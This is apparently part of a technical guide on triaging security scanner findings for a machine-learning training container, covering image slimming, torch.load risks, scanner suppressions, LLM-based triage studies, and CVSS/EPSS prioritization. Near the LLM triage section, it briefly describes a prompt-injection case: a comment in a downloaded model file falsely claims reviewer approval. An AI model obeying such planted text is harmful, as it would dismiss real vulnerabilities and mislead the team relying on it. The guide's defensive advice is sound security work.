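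### Ways to reduce the findings

**Smaller base images.** Moving from `devel` to `runtime` removes the compilers and headers, and is usually the easiest large reduction. However, the job can no longer compile anything. This affects custom GPU extensions and `torch.compile`, PyTorch's tool for speeding up models, which normally needs a C compiler while the job runs.

The example could go further and use a base image without CUDA libraries, because pip installs the ones `torch` needs. NVIDIA's documentation shows that the Docker option `--gpus all` gives any container image access to the GPU, including one built from plain Debian.

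**Multi-stage builds.** A `Dockerfile` can install or compile the software in one image and copy only the result into another. For the example, it might look like this:

```dockerfile
# Stage 1: has compilers, and is not part of the final image
FROM nvidia/cuda:12.4.1-devel-ubuntu22.04 AS build
RUN apt-get update && apt-get install -y --no-install-recommends \
    python3-dev python3-pip python3-venv
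RUN python3 -m venv /opt/venv
COPY requirements.txt .
RUN /opt/venv/bin/pip install -r requirements.txt

# Stage 2: the image that the cluster runs
FROM ubuntu:22.04
ENV NVIDIA_VISIBLE_DEVICES=all \
    NVIDIA_DRIVER_CAPABILITIES=compute,utility
RUN apt-get update && apt-get install -y --no-install-recommends python3 \
    && rm -rf /var/lib/apt/lists/*
COPY --from=build /opt/venv /opt/venv
WORKDIR /app
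COPY train.py config.yaml ./
CMD ["/opt/venv/bin/python", "train.py"]
```

The final image has no compiler, no git and only one copy of cuDNN. The Python packages are unchanged, so their findings remain. None of the example's packages needs compiling, so the first stage could also start from `ubuntu:22.04`.

Scanners can miss vulnerabilities in files that are copied without their package records. The `/opt/venv` folder keeps its `.dist-info` folders, so a scanner can still list the Python packages. But if someone copied `libcublas.so` out of the first stage, the library would arrive without Ubuntu's record of it, and the scanner could stop reporting its vulnerabilities. *From Hypervisor to Container* (2026) reports that DAVS, a research scanner for files added outside package managers, detected 68% of the vulnerabilities in real images and outperformed standard tools.

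**Deleting unused files** can remove the most from an image, as the 2022 study showed, but it is also the riskiest method. The tool keeps only the files that the test run opened, so a job that later resumes from a checkpoint or runs on another kind of GPU may need a deleted file and could fail days into a run. Zhang and colleagues first tried DockerSlim, a well-known tool, but it deleted GPU libraries that the jobs needed. They eventually used Cimplifier, which they had to modify before it worked on all their containers.

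A CVE scan of an image is unreliable if the image's package records have been deleted, so the scan should come before the deletion. An ordinary `RUN rm` in a later step does not make the image smaller, because the files stay in the earlier layer.

Several companies sell hardened images, which have fewer packages and frequent security updates. These companies also supply many of the published figures on such images. Fernandez and colleagues counted about 75 packages and 400 executables in Chainguard's PyTorch image, compared with 200 and 1,400 in the official one. Minimus's *pytorch* (2026), from another vendor, lists 44 packages for its own image and 245 for the official one, 118 of them in the base layer. Package counts are a poor measure of the amount of code, because PyTorch counts as one package whatever its size.

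Hardened images can still have findings. In November 2026, Chainguard listed seven CVEs for its PyTorch image, one of them high, on a page that also advertises "CVE-free container images". Chainguard also publishes advisories that tell scanners when a CVE does not affect one of its packages. These advisories can correct false alarms, but they mean a low count depends partly on the vendor's judgement of its own product.

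Independent evidence on "distroless" images, which contain little beyond an application and its dependencies, is limited and mixed. *Why Not Mitigate Vulnerabilities in Helm Charts?* (2023) cites research by Haque and Babar in which these images sometimes had more critical CVEs than the full-size versions. It also quotes a maintainer who found them impractical for applications that need various system packages.

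For a research team, the main drawback is inconvenience. Chainguard's production PyTorch image has no shell or diagnostic tools, so nobody can open a terminal in a stuck job to see what went wrong. Chainguard offers a development version with these tools, but using it for everything loses part of the benefit. Particular versions may also require a paid contract.

**Frequent rebuilds.** Most known flaws in an old image already have a fix. In the Docker Hub study, images updated within the past year had a median of 414 vulnerabilities, compared with 1,085 for older ones. A rebuild needs two options to have this effect:

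```bash
docker build --pull --no-cache -t example-train .
```

Docker may use an old local copy of the base image unless the build is run with `--pull`, and it may reuse an old `apt-get` layer without `--no-cache`. NVIDIA updates its supported tags to fix CVEs, so rebuilding from the same tag can bring in patched packages. NVIDIA eventually deletes old tags, so a team that must reproduce an old experiment should keep its own copy of the image.

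Rebuilding an image can change the results of an experiment if it also brings in new versions of Python packages. Installing from a lock file prevents this while still allowing updates to Ubuntu's packages. A running experiment can stay on one image digest while new experiments start from the latest build. Every machine has to download several gigabytes again after a rebuild, which is another reason to make the image smaller first.

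Rebuilding an image with updated packages fixes only flaws that have a patch, while removing software the job doesn't need also eliminates that software's unpatched flaws. The 2020 study of scientific images tested both methods on five images, and in two of them the combination left fewer vulnerabilities than either method alone. For the example, it makes sense to switch to the smaller base first, then install from a lock file, and then rebuild on a schedule. Hardened images are worth considering if the remaining operating-system findings take up much time. Deleting individual files is seldom worth the risk for training.

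### What an image scan cannot see

The scan covers only what is in the image before the job starts, so in the example it misses the remote model code, the checkpoint and the feature file. A folder mounted from the host can also replace files that the scanner examined. Some teams run `pip install` in a startup script, which adds packages after the scan. To include those packages, a team can save the output of `pip freeze` from the running job and scan that too.

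The scan can also miss vendored libraries and code compiled into other files, even though they are inside the image.

The host's software needs a separate check. A GPU container depends on the machine's NVIDIA driver and on the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which connects the container to the GPU and runs with high privileges on the host. In September 2024, NVIDIA fixed a toolkit flaw, CVE-2024-0132, that could let a malicious image gain access to the host's files. Rebuilding a training image would not have fixed it. These commands, run on the host itself, print the versions to compare with NVIDIA's and the Linux distribution's security bulletins:

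```bash
nvidia-smi --query-gpu=driver_version --format=csv,noheader
nvidia-ctk --version
uname -r
```

On a rented cluster, users may not be able to update any of the three, so the provider has to say which versions it runs and how quickly it installs fixes.

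## Deciding which code findings are real

A code finding matters if it lets someone do something they could not already do. A scanner usually can't determine this, because the answer depends on file permissions, installed versions and the people involved as much as on the code. Four questions settle most findings:

1. Who can write the input? Follow the value on the flagged line back to the file, setting or download that supplies it, and list everyone who can change that source.
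2. Does the line run in the job? Code from an old experiment may never run on the cluster.
3. What can the process reach? The job's credentials, disks and network connections determine how much harm hidden code could do.
4. Does a safer call exist? If one does the same work, switching to it may take less time than answering the other questions.

A flaw that lets someone run code through `config.yaml` gives them nothing new if they can already edit `train.py`, unless the job has more permissions than they do. This can happen when researchers submit settings to a service that runs every job under one shared account.

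A short trial run shows which lines execute. The `coverage` package records them:

```bash
coverage run train.py
coverage report -m
```

The report lists the lines that did not run in the trial. Not running is only weak evidence that a line is harmless, because some of these lines, such as code that resumes training after a crash, may still run in a real job.

To find out what the process can reach, it is best to run these commands inside a real job, because a cluster often adds disks and credentials that the image lacks:

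```bash
id -u                      # 0 means root
env | cut -d= -f1 | sort   # names of the settings, without their values
cat /proc/mounts           # disks, including shared ones
```

### Verdicts for the example project

The verdicts below assume an ordinary research group. `config.yaml` is in the repository, where a second person approves every change. The `checkpoints` and `data` folders are on a shared disk that everyone in the lab can write to. The feature file came from a public dataset, and another lab owns the model's repository. The job runs as root and can reach the internet. Each job runs every line of `train.py`, because the script has no functions or branches it could skip.

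| Flagged code | Who controls the input | Verdict | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| `HF_TOKEN` | Not relevant; anyone who can read the file can use the token | Real, urgent | Revoke it and read a new one from the environment |
| `trust_remote_code=True`, no revision | Another lab | Real, urgent | Remove the option and name a commit |
| `np.load(..., allow_pickle=True)` | The dataset's publisher and everyone in the lab | Real, urgent | Save plain arrays |
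| `torch.load(...)` | Everyone in the lab | Real | PyTorch 2.10.0 or later, with `weights_only=True` |
| `yaml.load(...)` | People who can already change `train.py` | Low risk | `yaml.safe_load(f)` |
| `mkdir` with `shell=True` | People who can already change `train.py` | Low risk | `os.makedirs(...)` |
| `import subprocess` | Nobody | Harmless | Delete it once `os.makedirs` replaces the command |

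The two low-risk lines are still worth changing, since each fix takes a minute and they would no longer be low-risk if the team later accepted settings from a web form. Fixing only the `mkdir` line would achieve little, because `yaml.load` reads the same file first and can run code from it.

If the model's repository contains no Python files, `trust_remote_code` has no effect yet, but the owner could add some later and the next job would run them.

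The `np.load` fix needs some preparation. The current feature file holds a pickled dictionary, so it will not load with pickle turned off. Someone has to convert it once, in a container that has no credentials and that Docker started with `--network none`:

```python
import numpy as np

old = np.load("data/features.npy", allow_pickle=True).item()
np.savez("data/features.npz",
         input_ids=old["input_ids"], labels=old["labels"])
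```

After `config.yaml` gains the new file name and a `model_commit` setting, the repaired lines look like this:

```python
with open("config.yaml") as f:
    cfg = yaml.safe_load(f)

os.makedirs(cfg["out_dir"], exist_ok=True)

model = AutoModelForSequenceClassification.from_pretrained(
    cfg["model"], revision=cfg["model_commit"],
    token=os.environ["HF_TOKEN"],
)
model.load_state_dict(
    torch.load(cfg["checkpoint"], map_location="cpu", weights_only=True)
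)

data = np.load(cfg["features"], allow_pickle=False)
```

### Why `torch.load` needs the dependency list

Bandit flags the original `torch.load` line whichever version of PyTorch the job uses, but the danger depends heavily on the version. According to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*, the restricted mode, `weights_only=True`, became the default in version 2.6 unless the caller passes its own `pickle_module`. In this mode, the loader can't import anything while it reads the file.

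Both known flaws in `torch.load` affect its restricted mode, which PyTorch's documentation had presented as safe. The GitHub Advisory Database lists the 2025 flaw, CVE-2025-32434, as critical and links to PyTorch's advisory.

The 2026 flaw, fixed in version 2.10.0, arose because the loader applied dictionary instructions to objects that were not dictionaries and did not check that a tensor's declared size matched the data in the file. A crafted checkpoint could therefore corrupt memory and, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-24747 Detail*, possibly run code.

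The table shows what a malicious checkpoint could do in each case.

| PyTorch version | Option not set | `weights_only=True` | `weights_only=False` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2.6.0 | Run code | Run code through CVE-2025-32434 | Run code |
| 2.6.0 up to 2.10.0 | Corrupt memory, possibly run code | Corrupt memory, possibly run code | Run code |
| 2.10.0 or later | Neither known flaw applies | Neither known flaw applies | Run code |

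The example uses version 2.5.1 and does not set the option, so the finding is real. The same line would be much less concerning under version 2.14. `train.py` does not show which version is installed, so whoever judges the finding needs the list of installed packages.

The code scan can also miss a real flaw. If someone adds `weights_only=True` but stays on PyTorch 2.5.1, Bandit's finding disappears, but CVE-2025-32434 still applies and only the SCA scan would report it. That SCA finding may matter even if `train.py` never sets `weights_only=True`, because Transformers can call `torch.load` itself when a model's weights are in the older pickle format.

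Who can write the checkpoint matters as much as the PyTorch version. The team can close the finding if the job runs a current version, created the file itself, and has the only account that can write to the folder. A shared folder exposes the job to every colleague's account, including a stolen one. For a stranger's checkpoint, even the latest version isn't enough. PyTorch warns that the restricted mode doesn't prevent denial-of-service attacks, such as a file that exhausts the machine's memory, and that memory corruption might still be possible. The safetensors format is a better choice for such files.

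A file can also load successfully and cause trouble later. A sparse tensor stores only its nonzero values and their positions, and an invalid position could make later code read outside the tensor's memory. In restricted mode, the current version of PyTorch checks these positions as it loads the file.

Several settings outside the flagged line can change the verdict. `TORCH_FORCE_NO_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD=1`, an environment variable, turns the restricted mode off for every call that does not set the option. This is a good reason to write `weights_only=True` even where it is the default. `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD=1` does the opposite, and it overrides every call, including those inside libraries. A team can use it as a quick protection while it repairs old code. This search finds most of the relevant settings:

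```bash
grep -rnE "TORCH_FORCE|pickle_module|safe_globals|weights_only=False" .
```

Helper functions can also hide the version problem from a reviewer who trusts their names. Microsoft's ONNX Runtime, a program for running models, has a helper named `_torch_load_weights_only()`. According to onnxruntime's *Use weights_only=True for remaining torch.load() calls*, it falls back to an ordinary `torch.load` on PyTorch versions too old to support the `weights_only` option.

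Some older checkpoints contain whole model objects and fail to load in restricted mode. PyTorch's error message first suggests `weights_only=False`, with a warning to do this only for a trusted file, and people in a hurry may skip the warning. A better first step is to list what the file needs beyond the permitted types:

```python
import torch

print(torch.serialization.get_unsafe_globals_in_checkpoint(
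    "checkpoints/last.pt"))
```

This reads the file without running its instructions. If the list contains only familiar classes, the team can permit them with `torch.serialization.add_safe_globals`. The list can omit types that the file builds during loading, such as some NumPy number types, so a harmless checkpoint may still fail to load once or twice after that. The team should not need to permit any classes for the example's checkpoint if an earlier run of `train.py` created it, because the script saves only the model's weights.

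### Suppressions, baselines and rule tuning

Once a team has judged a finding, it will not want to review that finding again after every scan. But each way of suppressing a finding can also hide a later problem.

A suppression is a comment that stops a scanner from reporting one line. Bandit uses `# nosec` and Semgrep uses `# nosemgrep`. Either comment silences every rule on the line unless it names a particular one. Suppose a team upgrades to PyTorch 2.14 and closes the finding like this:

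```python
state = torch.load(path)  # nosec B614
```

Six months later, a colleague needs an old checkpoint, gets the error message and adds `weights_only=False`. The comment is still there, so Bandit reports nothing.

A baseline is a saved list of existing findings. Later scans report only findings that are not on the list, so a team can adopt a scanner without first fixing hundreds of old lines. However, an old line can become dangerous without changing. If someone edits `config.yaml` so that `checkpoint` points to a file from an untrusted source, the `torch.load` line stays the same and the scanner still doesn't report it. Some tools may also match findings by file and message instead of exact position. Such a tool could mistake a second `torch.load` in the same file for the old one and not report it. A team can check how its tool behaves by adding a second `torch.load` to a scratch copy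 of the file and scanning it against the baseline.

Rule tuning means turning off a rule, narrowing it or excluding folders from the scan. Turning off Bandit's `assert` rule is usually safe for model code. Turning off B105 because it flags text tokens as passwords is riskier, since you could miss a real password that the secrets scanner has no pattern for. A rule that ignores every call with `weights_only=True` is safe only while everyone runs a recent PyTorch.

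*QASecClaw* (Ameen, Alam and Islam, 2026) notes that developers who see too many false warnings may disable rules or stop reading the results. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a useful safeguard at the Chinese technology company Tencent, where a developer who dismisses an alarm must write down the reason and a different reviewer then checks it.

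For a small team, a comment can hold the same information:

```python
# Reviewed 2026-12-05 by A. Example. Only this job's account can write
# to checkpoints/. Needs torch>=2.10.0. Review again by 2027-06-05.
state = torch.load(path, map_location="cpu")  # nosec B614
```

The version condition should also go into `requirements.txt`, where the installer enforces it. Every few months, and after any change to who can write the inputs, the team should run a scan that ignores the suppressions:

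```bash
bandit -r . --ignore-nosec
semgrep --config p/python --config p/trailofbits --config rules/ \
  --disable-nosem .
```

### How language models judge findings

A language model can do part of this triage. Usually, the model receives each finding with some of the surrounding code and classifies it as real or a false positive. This is a narrower task than searching a whole project for vulnerabilities. Published systems differ mainly in what code they give the model and whether anything checks its reasoning.

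QASecClaw has the simplest design. Semgrep scans the code, and the model Qwen 3.5 Plus then reads the flagged files in batches of 15. If a request fails or the answer is malformed, the system keeps every finding in the batch. This precaution is worth copying in any triage tool, because otherwise a network fault could delete real findings.

*ZeroFalse* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2025) starts from CodeQL alerts and gives the model the path that the data takes through the program, along with a short guide to the type of weakness. LLM4PFA, the best method in the Tencent study, extracts the conditions that must hold for the program to reach the flagged line and uses the model to help judge whether they can all hold at once.

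*VULNSAGE* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) adds a check on the model's reasoning. The system first collects the code connected to the flagged line. The model, GPT-5.5, must support its verdict with specific facts about the program, such as which object a function receives. Conventional program analysis then tests those facts, and a verdict without adequate support becomes "uncertain".

*SASTBENCH* (Feiglin and Dar, 2026) is a benchmark for triage agents. It combines 299 known vulnerabilities with 2,438 Semgrep findings presumed false, and gives each agent access to the whole repository.

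The table puts the results on the same two measures.

| Study | Code | Findings | False alarms removed | Real findings kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feiglin and Dar, best agent | 38 languages, including Python | 2,737 | 65% | 58% |
| Iranmanesh and colleagues, GPT-5 on real projects | Java | 58 | 91% | 100% |
| Ameen and colleagues | Synthetic Java | 1,833 | 89% | 97% |
| Du and colleagues, LLM4PFA | Mainly C and C++ | 433 | 94–98% | 75–88% |
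| Chen and colleagues | C and C++ | 187 | 92% | 94% |

SastBench has by far the worst results, and part of the reason may be its labels. It counts a Semgrep finding as false if the finding has a different weakness type from the project's known CVE and is in a different function, so a dangerous `torch.load` that nobody had reported would count as a false alarm. The findings labelled real also come from a different source than those labelled false, which may make the two easier to tell apart than real and false findings would be in practice. To test for this, Feiglin and Dar trained simple classifiers to look for superficial differences. The best classifier scored 0.26 on held-out data, on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. The best agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro with a detailed prompt, scored 0.15 on the full set. The benchmark is therefore a poor measure of exactly how good an agent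 is, but it is reasonable evidence that the agents of 2025 could not reliably tell real findings from false ones.

ZeroFalse kept every real finding with both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but there were only 23 to keep. GPT-5 removed 32 of the 35 false alarms, while Gemini 2.5 Pro removed only 8. The paper defines "recall" as the ability to detect real vulnerabilities, but its figures fit only if recall means the share of false alarms removed. Two of the seven projects supplied 29 of the false alarms and no real findings, so the result may reflect those projects more than Java code in general.

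QASecClaw cut false positives from 560 to 64 but lost 40 of Semgrep's 1,273 real findings, a 3.1% drop in recall. Of those 40, 33 were trust boundary violations, in which a program mixes trusted and untrusted data. Recall for that type fell from 82% to 42%. Ameen and colleagues suggest that these cases depend on a program's design and security policy, which the code may not show. Whether a training program can trust a checkpoint on a shared disk depends on the same information.

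In the Tencent study, a plain prompt barely helped the models identify real findings. Between 26% and 29% of the findings they called real were real, compared with 24% of all findings. LLM4PFA did far better, but it kept at most 88% of the real bugs, and the company expects a tool to keep 90%. Some of the same researchers developed LLM4PFA, so an independent test would be useful. The methods still have a strong financial case, because they cost at most $0.12 per alarm, while a person needs 10 to 20 minutes. The models' written explanations also cut the time a person needs to check an alarm from about ten minutes to three.

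With GPT-5.5, VulnSAGE rejected 89 of 97 false alarms and kept 85 of 90 real defects. An earlier, simpler system using the same model rejected 86 of the 97, so VulnSAGE's elaborate design added little to the rejection of false alarms. On 48 findings from the image library libtiff, however, VulnSAGE called four false alarms real with its check on the model's reasoning and 14 without it.

Chen and colleagues also ran VulnSAGE on 45,440 alerts from 200 popular projects. It kept 1,040 and produced working demonstrations of 104 separate defects. Maintainers had responded to 26 of these and confirmed 24. This is good evidence that the system finds real bugs, but nobody checked how many of the roughly 44,400 alerts it discarded were real.

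### The effect of how many findings are real

Nearly half of the findings in VulnSAGE's test were real. Most scans have a much lower share, and this changes how far a team can trust a positive verdict, even if the system works exactly as well as before. If *p* is the share of findings that are real, *k* the share of real findings the system keeps, and *f* the share of false alarms it fails to remove, then:

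```text
precision = (p × k) / (p × k + (1 - p) × f)
```

In its own test, VulnSAGE kept 85 of 90 real findings (*k* = 94.4%) and 8 of 97 false ones (*f* = 8.2%). Of the 93 findings that remained, 85 were real, a precision of 91%.

Suppose a scan produces 1,000 findings and only 50 are real. The system keeps about 47 of the 50 and discards about three. It also keeps 8.2% of the 950 false alarms, which is about 78. A person then has about 125 findings to read, and precision falls to about 38%.

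| Real findings per 1,000 | Real, kept | False, kept | Precision | Real, discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 481 (as in the test) | 455 | 43 | 91% | 27 |
| 200 | 189 | 66 | 74% | 11 |
| 50 | 47 | 78 | 38% | 3 |
| 10 | 9 | 82 | 10% | Fewer than 1 |

These figures assume that a person reviews false alarms marked "uncertain". Two of the eight false alarms that VulnSAGE failed to reject were marked this way, and leaving them out would raise the 38% to about 45%. The libtiff findings give a rough check on the arithmetic. Only five of the 48 were real, and four of the system's eight positive verdicts were correct.

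A model with 38% precision can still save time. At ten minutes per finding, reading the 126 it kept takes about 21 hours, compared with about 167 hours for all 1,000. The three defects it discarded are a harder problem because they are difficult to find again. A random check of 100 of the 874 discarded findings has only about a 30% chance of including at least one of them. It is safer to decide in advance which types of finding a model must not discard. For training code, I would include unsafe deserialization, remote model code and live credentials.

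### How far the results apply to training code

None of these five studies tested training scripts. The Java tests are mostly web applications, where untrusted data arrives in a request. The C and C++ tests cover memory errors and similar bugs, so they are relevant to a team's own compiled extensions but not to `train.py`. SastBench includes Python, but its main results combine Python with the other languages.

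The closest evidence comes from *Leveraging Large Language Models for Command Injection Vulnerability Analysis in Python* (Wang, Chen and Wang, 2025), which tested GPT-4 on 190 functions that call `eval`, `subprocess.run` or similar. Of these, 158 came from PyTorch, TensorFlow and scikit-learn. GPT-4 correctly identified 67 vulnerable functions, missed 15 and raised 31 false alarms. The model is now old, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

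The researchers confirmed the 67 vulnerabilities by running tests, written by GPT-4, that passed a malicious command straight to each function. One PyTorch function puts a process number into a shell command, so a test that supplies a command instead of a number will succeed. But this doesn't show that an attacker could ever choose the process number. Many of the 67 would probably turn out to be harmless once someone checked who can control the input.

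Current models are stronger than those in these studies, and they would probably judge the code better. They still need facts that are not in the repository. A team can supply them in a short file that accompanies every finding:

```text
Installed: torch 2.5.1, transformers 4.46.3 (full list attached)
config.yaml: a second person approves every change
checkpoints/: everyone in the lab can write
data/features.npy: downloaded from a public dataset
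Model repository: belongs to another lab
The job runs as root and can reach the internet
```

The prompt should also tell the model to ignore any instructions inside the code, as ZeroFalse's does, because a downloaded model file could contain a comment claiming that a reviewer has already approved it.

The seven verdicts on the example project can serve as a first test. If the model receives the file above and still dismisses the `np.load` line, it shouldn't be used to discard findings. If it passes, someone should judge about 50 of the team's own findings by hand and compare the results with the model's before the team lets it close any without review.

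## Deciding which dependency and image findings to fix first

A known vulnerability comes with public information that a code finding lacks, such as a severity score, an estimate of how likely attackers are to use it, and often a fixed version. This information doesn't describe the team's own training job, so to rank the findings well, the team has to combine it with facts about what the job reads, runs and exposes.

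### What a CVSS score measures

CVSS rates how much damage a flaw could do and how easily an attacker could use it. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are high, and scores from 9.0 are critical. Version 4.0 is the newest, but version 3 remains the most widely used, according to Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*. If a flaw's effects stay within the vulnerable component, version 3.1 calculates the basic score like this:

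```text
impact         = 6.42 × (1 - (1 - C) × (1 - I) × (1 - A))
exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI
score          = impact + exploitability, rounded up to one decimal
```

C, I and A measure the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and each is 0.56 if the loss is total. The other four values describe how the attacker reaches the software, how complex the attack is, what account it needs, and whether a user must act first.

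The 2026 flaw in `torch.load` has the highest rating for all three losses, so its impact is 5.87. Its exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62, or 2.84. The sum is 8.71, which rounds up to a score of 8.8. The last factor is 0.62 because someone has to load the file. Without that requirement, the factor would be 0.85 and the score would be 9.8.

Each input has only a few possible values, so thousands of flaws get identical scores. Any flaw of this kind scores 9.8 if a stranger can easily exploit it over a network, without an account or a user's help, to gain total control.

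The ratings also depend on who assigns them. NVIDIA rated CVE-2025-33179 as exploitable only from an adjacent network, but NIST's analyst, lacking information, chose any network, according to NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for NVIDIA Corporation as of 07/17/2026* (2026). That choice raises the score from 8.0 to 8.8. A team can replace such ratings with its own through the optional environmental metrics in CVSS.

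### EPSS and the lists of exploited vulnerabilities

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a CVE in the next 30 days. FIRST, an association of security response teams that also maintains CVSS, updates the scores daily. A machine-learning model calculates them from about 1,400 signals, including published exploit code, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center. A score of 0.02 means a 2% chance that somebody will exploit the flaw somewhere, not necessarily on the team's own cluster.

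EPSS version 5 went live on 15 June 2026 and covers more than 318,000 CVEs. Empirical Security, which develops the model, reports in *EPSS V5 Is Here* that it scores 0.633 for ranking exploited flaws above the rest, up from 0.514 for version 4. Random guessing would score about 0.025, and a perfect model would score 1.

A new version of the scoring model can change a flaw's score even if nothing about the flaw has changed. cvelogic's *CVE-2026-5213* shows the estimate for one CVE rising from 0.04% to 0.71% on the day version 5 went live. A rule such as "fix everything above 0.5%" would have started to include it that day. Teams that use a threshold should check how many findings it selects after each new version.

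CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue lists flaws that attackers have already used. It had 1,814 entries in early December 2026, according to 0dayNews' *CISA KEV Remediation Deadlines*. The company VulnCheck keeps a similar list that includes CISA's entries and has 4,599 CVEs, according to *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026). A flaw's absence from CISA's list is therefore weak evidence that nobody is using it.

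EPSS and both lists depend on somebody noticing attacks. A malicious checkpoint that runs once on a private cluster may never appear in their data, so a low EPSS score is less reassuring for a file-loading flaw than for a flaw in a public web server.

Recent versions of Grype include these signals in their output. This command puts them in one table, using the scan from the previous section on images:

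```bash
jq -r '.matches[] | [
  .vulnerability.id, .artifact.name, .artifact.version,
  .vulnerability.severity,
  (.vulnerability.epss[0].epss // "none"),
  ((.vulnerability.knownExploited // []) | length > 0),
  .vulnerability.fix.state
] | @tsv' grype.json | sort -u > ranked.tsv
```

The last three columns show the EPSS estimate, whether the flaw is on CISA's list, and whether a fix exists. Whether a fix exists affects what a team can do about a flaw, but not how dangerous the flaw is, so a report that omits flaws without a fix may leave out the ones that most need some other protection.

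### How well the scores predict exploitation

Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, tested CVSS and EPSS as a busy team might use them. They reconstructed each CVE's scores as they stood 30 days after publication, selected the top 5% under each system, and counted how many of those CVEs CISA added to its list in the following 180 days.

| CVEs published | Selected by each system | Later on CISA's list | Caught by CVSS | Caught by EPSS |
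|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 March to December 2025 | 1,919 of 38,368 | 40 | 5 | 16 |
| January to March 2026 | 758 of 15,141 | 11 | 4 | 3 |

EPSS did clearly better in 2025. The CVSS result depended partly on luck, because 3,743 CVEs tied at 9.8, only 1,678 of them fitted on the list, and the researchers chose among them by publication date. Even the best choice among the tied CVEs would have caught only nine. In early 2026, a different tie-break could have given CVSS anything from one to five, so that result favours neither system.

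Both systems missed 21 of the 40 CVEs in 2025. EPSS caught 16, but it selected 1,919 CVEs in total, most of which never reached CISA's list. The test used version 4 of EPSS, so version 5 might do better.

Waiting for the scores to settle can also delay urgent fixes. CISA had already listed 92 of the 2025 CVEs by the end of the 30 days, more than twice as many as it added in the next 180. CVSS and EPSS scores can move in opposite directions during that month. CVE-2025-68613 had a CVSS score of 9.9 and an EPSS estimate of 3.5% a week after publication. By day 30, NVD had published its own, lower CVSS score of 8.8, while the EPSS estimate had risen to 63.8%. CISA listed the flaw in March 2026.

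Koscinski and colleagues, who are more critical of EPSS, found that fewer than 20% of the CVEs on CISA's list had ever had an EPSS estimate above 50% before CISA listed them. This is a good reason not to wait for a high estimate before fixing a flaw. The finding is compatible with the 2025 result above, because a flaw with an estimate of 5% can still rank well above most others.

### CISA's move away from severity scores

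In June 2026, CISA replaced its patching rules for US federal agencies with Binding Operational Directive 26-04. CISA (2026) described the aim as fixing high-risk flaws quickly and deferring lower-risk ones. Agencies no longer have to rank flaws by CVSS. They now consider four factors, according to Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*:

1. Is the system publicly reachable?
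2. Is the flaw on CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities?
3. Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
4. Would a successful attack give partial or total control?

Agencies must fix the most dangerous combinations within three days and also look for signs that attackers have already broken in. Some low-risk flaws can wait until the system's next major upgrade. Agencies have until about 7 December 2026 to meet the new deadlines in every case.

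CISA encourages other organizations to do the same. For training, however, the first factor should be changed to whether untrusted data can reach the vulnerable code, because untrusted input arrives mainly in files.

### What a training job exposes

The same flaw can be urgent in one job and irrelevant in another. The table compares four flaws in software for machine learning.

| Flaw | CVSS | Urgent if | Can usually wait if |
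|---|---|---|---|
| Login bypass in the NVIDIA Flare dashboard | 9.8 | The team runs the dashboard | The job only imports the package |
| No login on older Ray dashboards | 9.8 | Others can reach the port | The job never starts Ray |
| Unsafe deserialization in NVIDIA BioNeMo | 8.8 | The job loads other people's files | The job loads only files it wrote |
| `libwebp` flaw in Pillow 10.0.0 | 8.8 | The job opens scraped images | The job reads only text, like `train.py` |

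NVIDIA Flare trains one model across several organizations, and BioNeMo trains models for biology. The Flare flaw has a CVSS score of 9.8, but vuln.today gives it an EPSS estimate of only 0.1%. The site had no EPSS estimate for BioNeMo.

A team should check what its job exposes instead of assuming. These commands inspect a running container, here named `job`:

```bash
# Ports on which the job accepts connections
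docker exec job ss -ltn

# Compiled libraries that the job has loaded
docker exec job cat /proc/1/maps |
  grep -oE '/[^ ]+\.so[^ ]*' | sort -u
```

The first needs the `ss` tool in the image. The second assumes that the training script is the container's main process, as it is in the example. A job that trains on several machines will normally have open ports, so flaws in its communication software count as exposed.

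The second list is only a starting point for judging reachability. The job may never call the vulnerable function in a listed library, and it may later load a library that isn't on the list, for example when it first reads a different kind of file.

### From 400 findings to a short list

Suppose the team behind the example project starts training an image classifier on photos scraped from the web. The new container image is built on NVIDIA's `devel` base and still contains `torch` 2.5.1, Ray 2.9.1 and Pillow 10.0.0. The job runs on one machine, never starts Ray and has no open ports. It can reach the internet, and it loads checkpoints from a shared disk. Trivy and Grype together report 400 findings. The numbers here are invented.

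Trivy and Grype reported 140 of the same flaws. Grype lists many Python flaws under GitHub's identifiers while Trivy uses CVE numbers, so the team has to match the identifiers to find these duplicates. Another 30 findings repeat a flaw already listed under another package that Ubuntu builds from the same source. Removing both kinds of duplicate leaves 230 findings.

A fixed version exists for 150 of the 230 findings. The team lists the other 80 separately because it may still need to protect the job from them.

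**Exposure.** The team sets aside 173 findings. Of these, 119 are kernel flaws reported against `linux-libc-dev`, which contains only header files. Another 31 are in network services that the job doesn't start, including Ray's dashboard. The other 23 are in compilers and similar tools that read only the team's own files.

Of the remaining 57 findings, 26 are in packages that the job never loads and 18 are in functions that it apparently never calls. This leaves 13 that may be reachable.

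| After this step | Fix exists | No fix yet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw output of both scanners | Not yet checked | Not yet checked | 400 |
| Duplicates and fix availability | 150 | 80 | 230 |
| Exposure | 48 | 9 | 57 |
| Reachability | 11 | 2 | 13 |

The 11 findings with a fix need only three updates. Six are in Pillow, three in OpenSSL and two in `torch`. Pillow comes first because it opens strangers' files and its `libwebp` flaw is on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities. `torch` is next because anyone in the lab can replace a checkpoint it loads. OpenSSL needs only a rebuild with current Ubuntu packages, which can happen at the same time.

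The two findings without a fix are in an image library that another package bundles. Until a fix is available, the team can convert the photos to plain arrays in a separate container with no credentials or network access. The training job then reads only the arrays.

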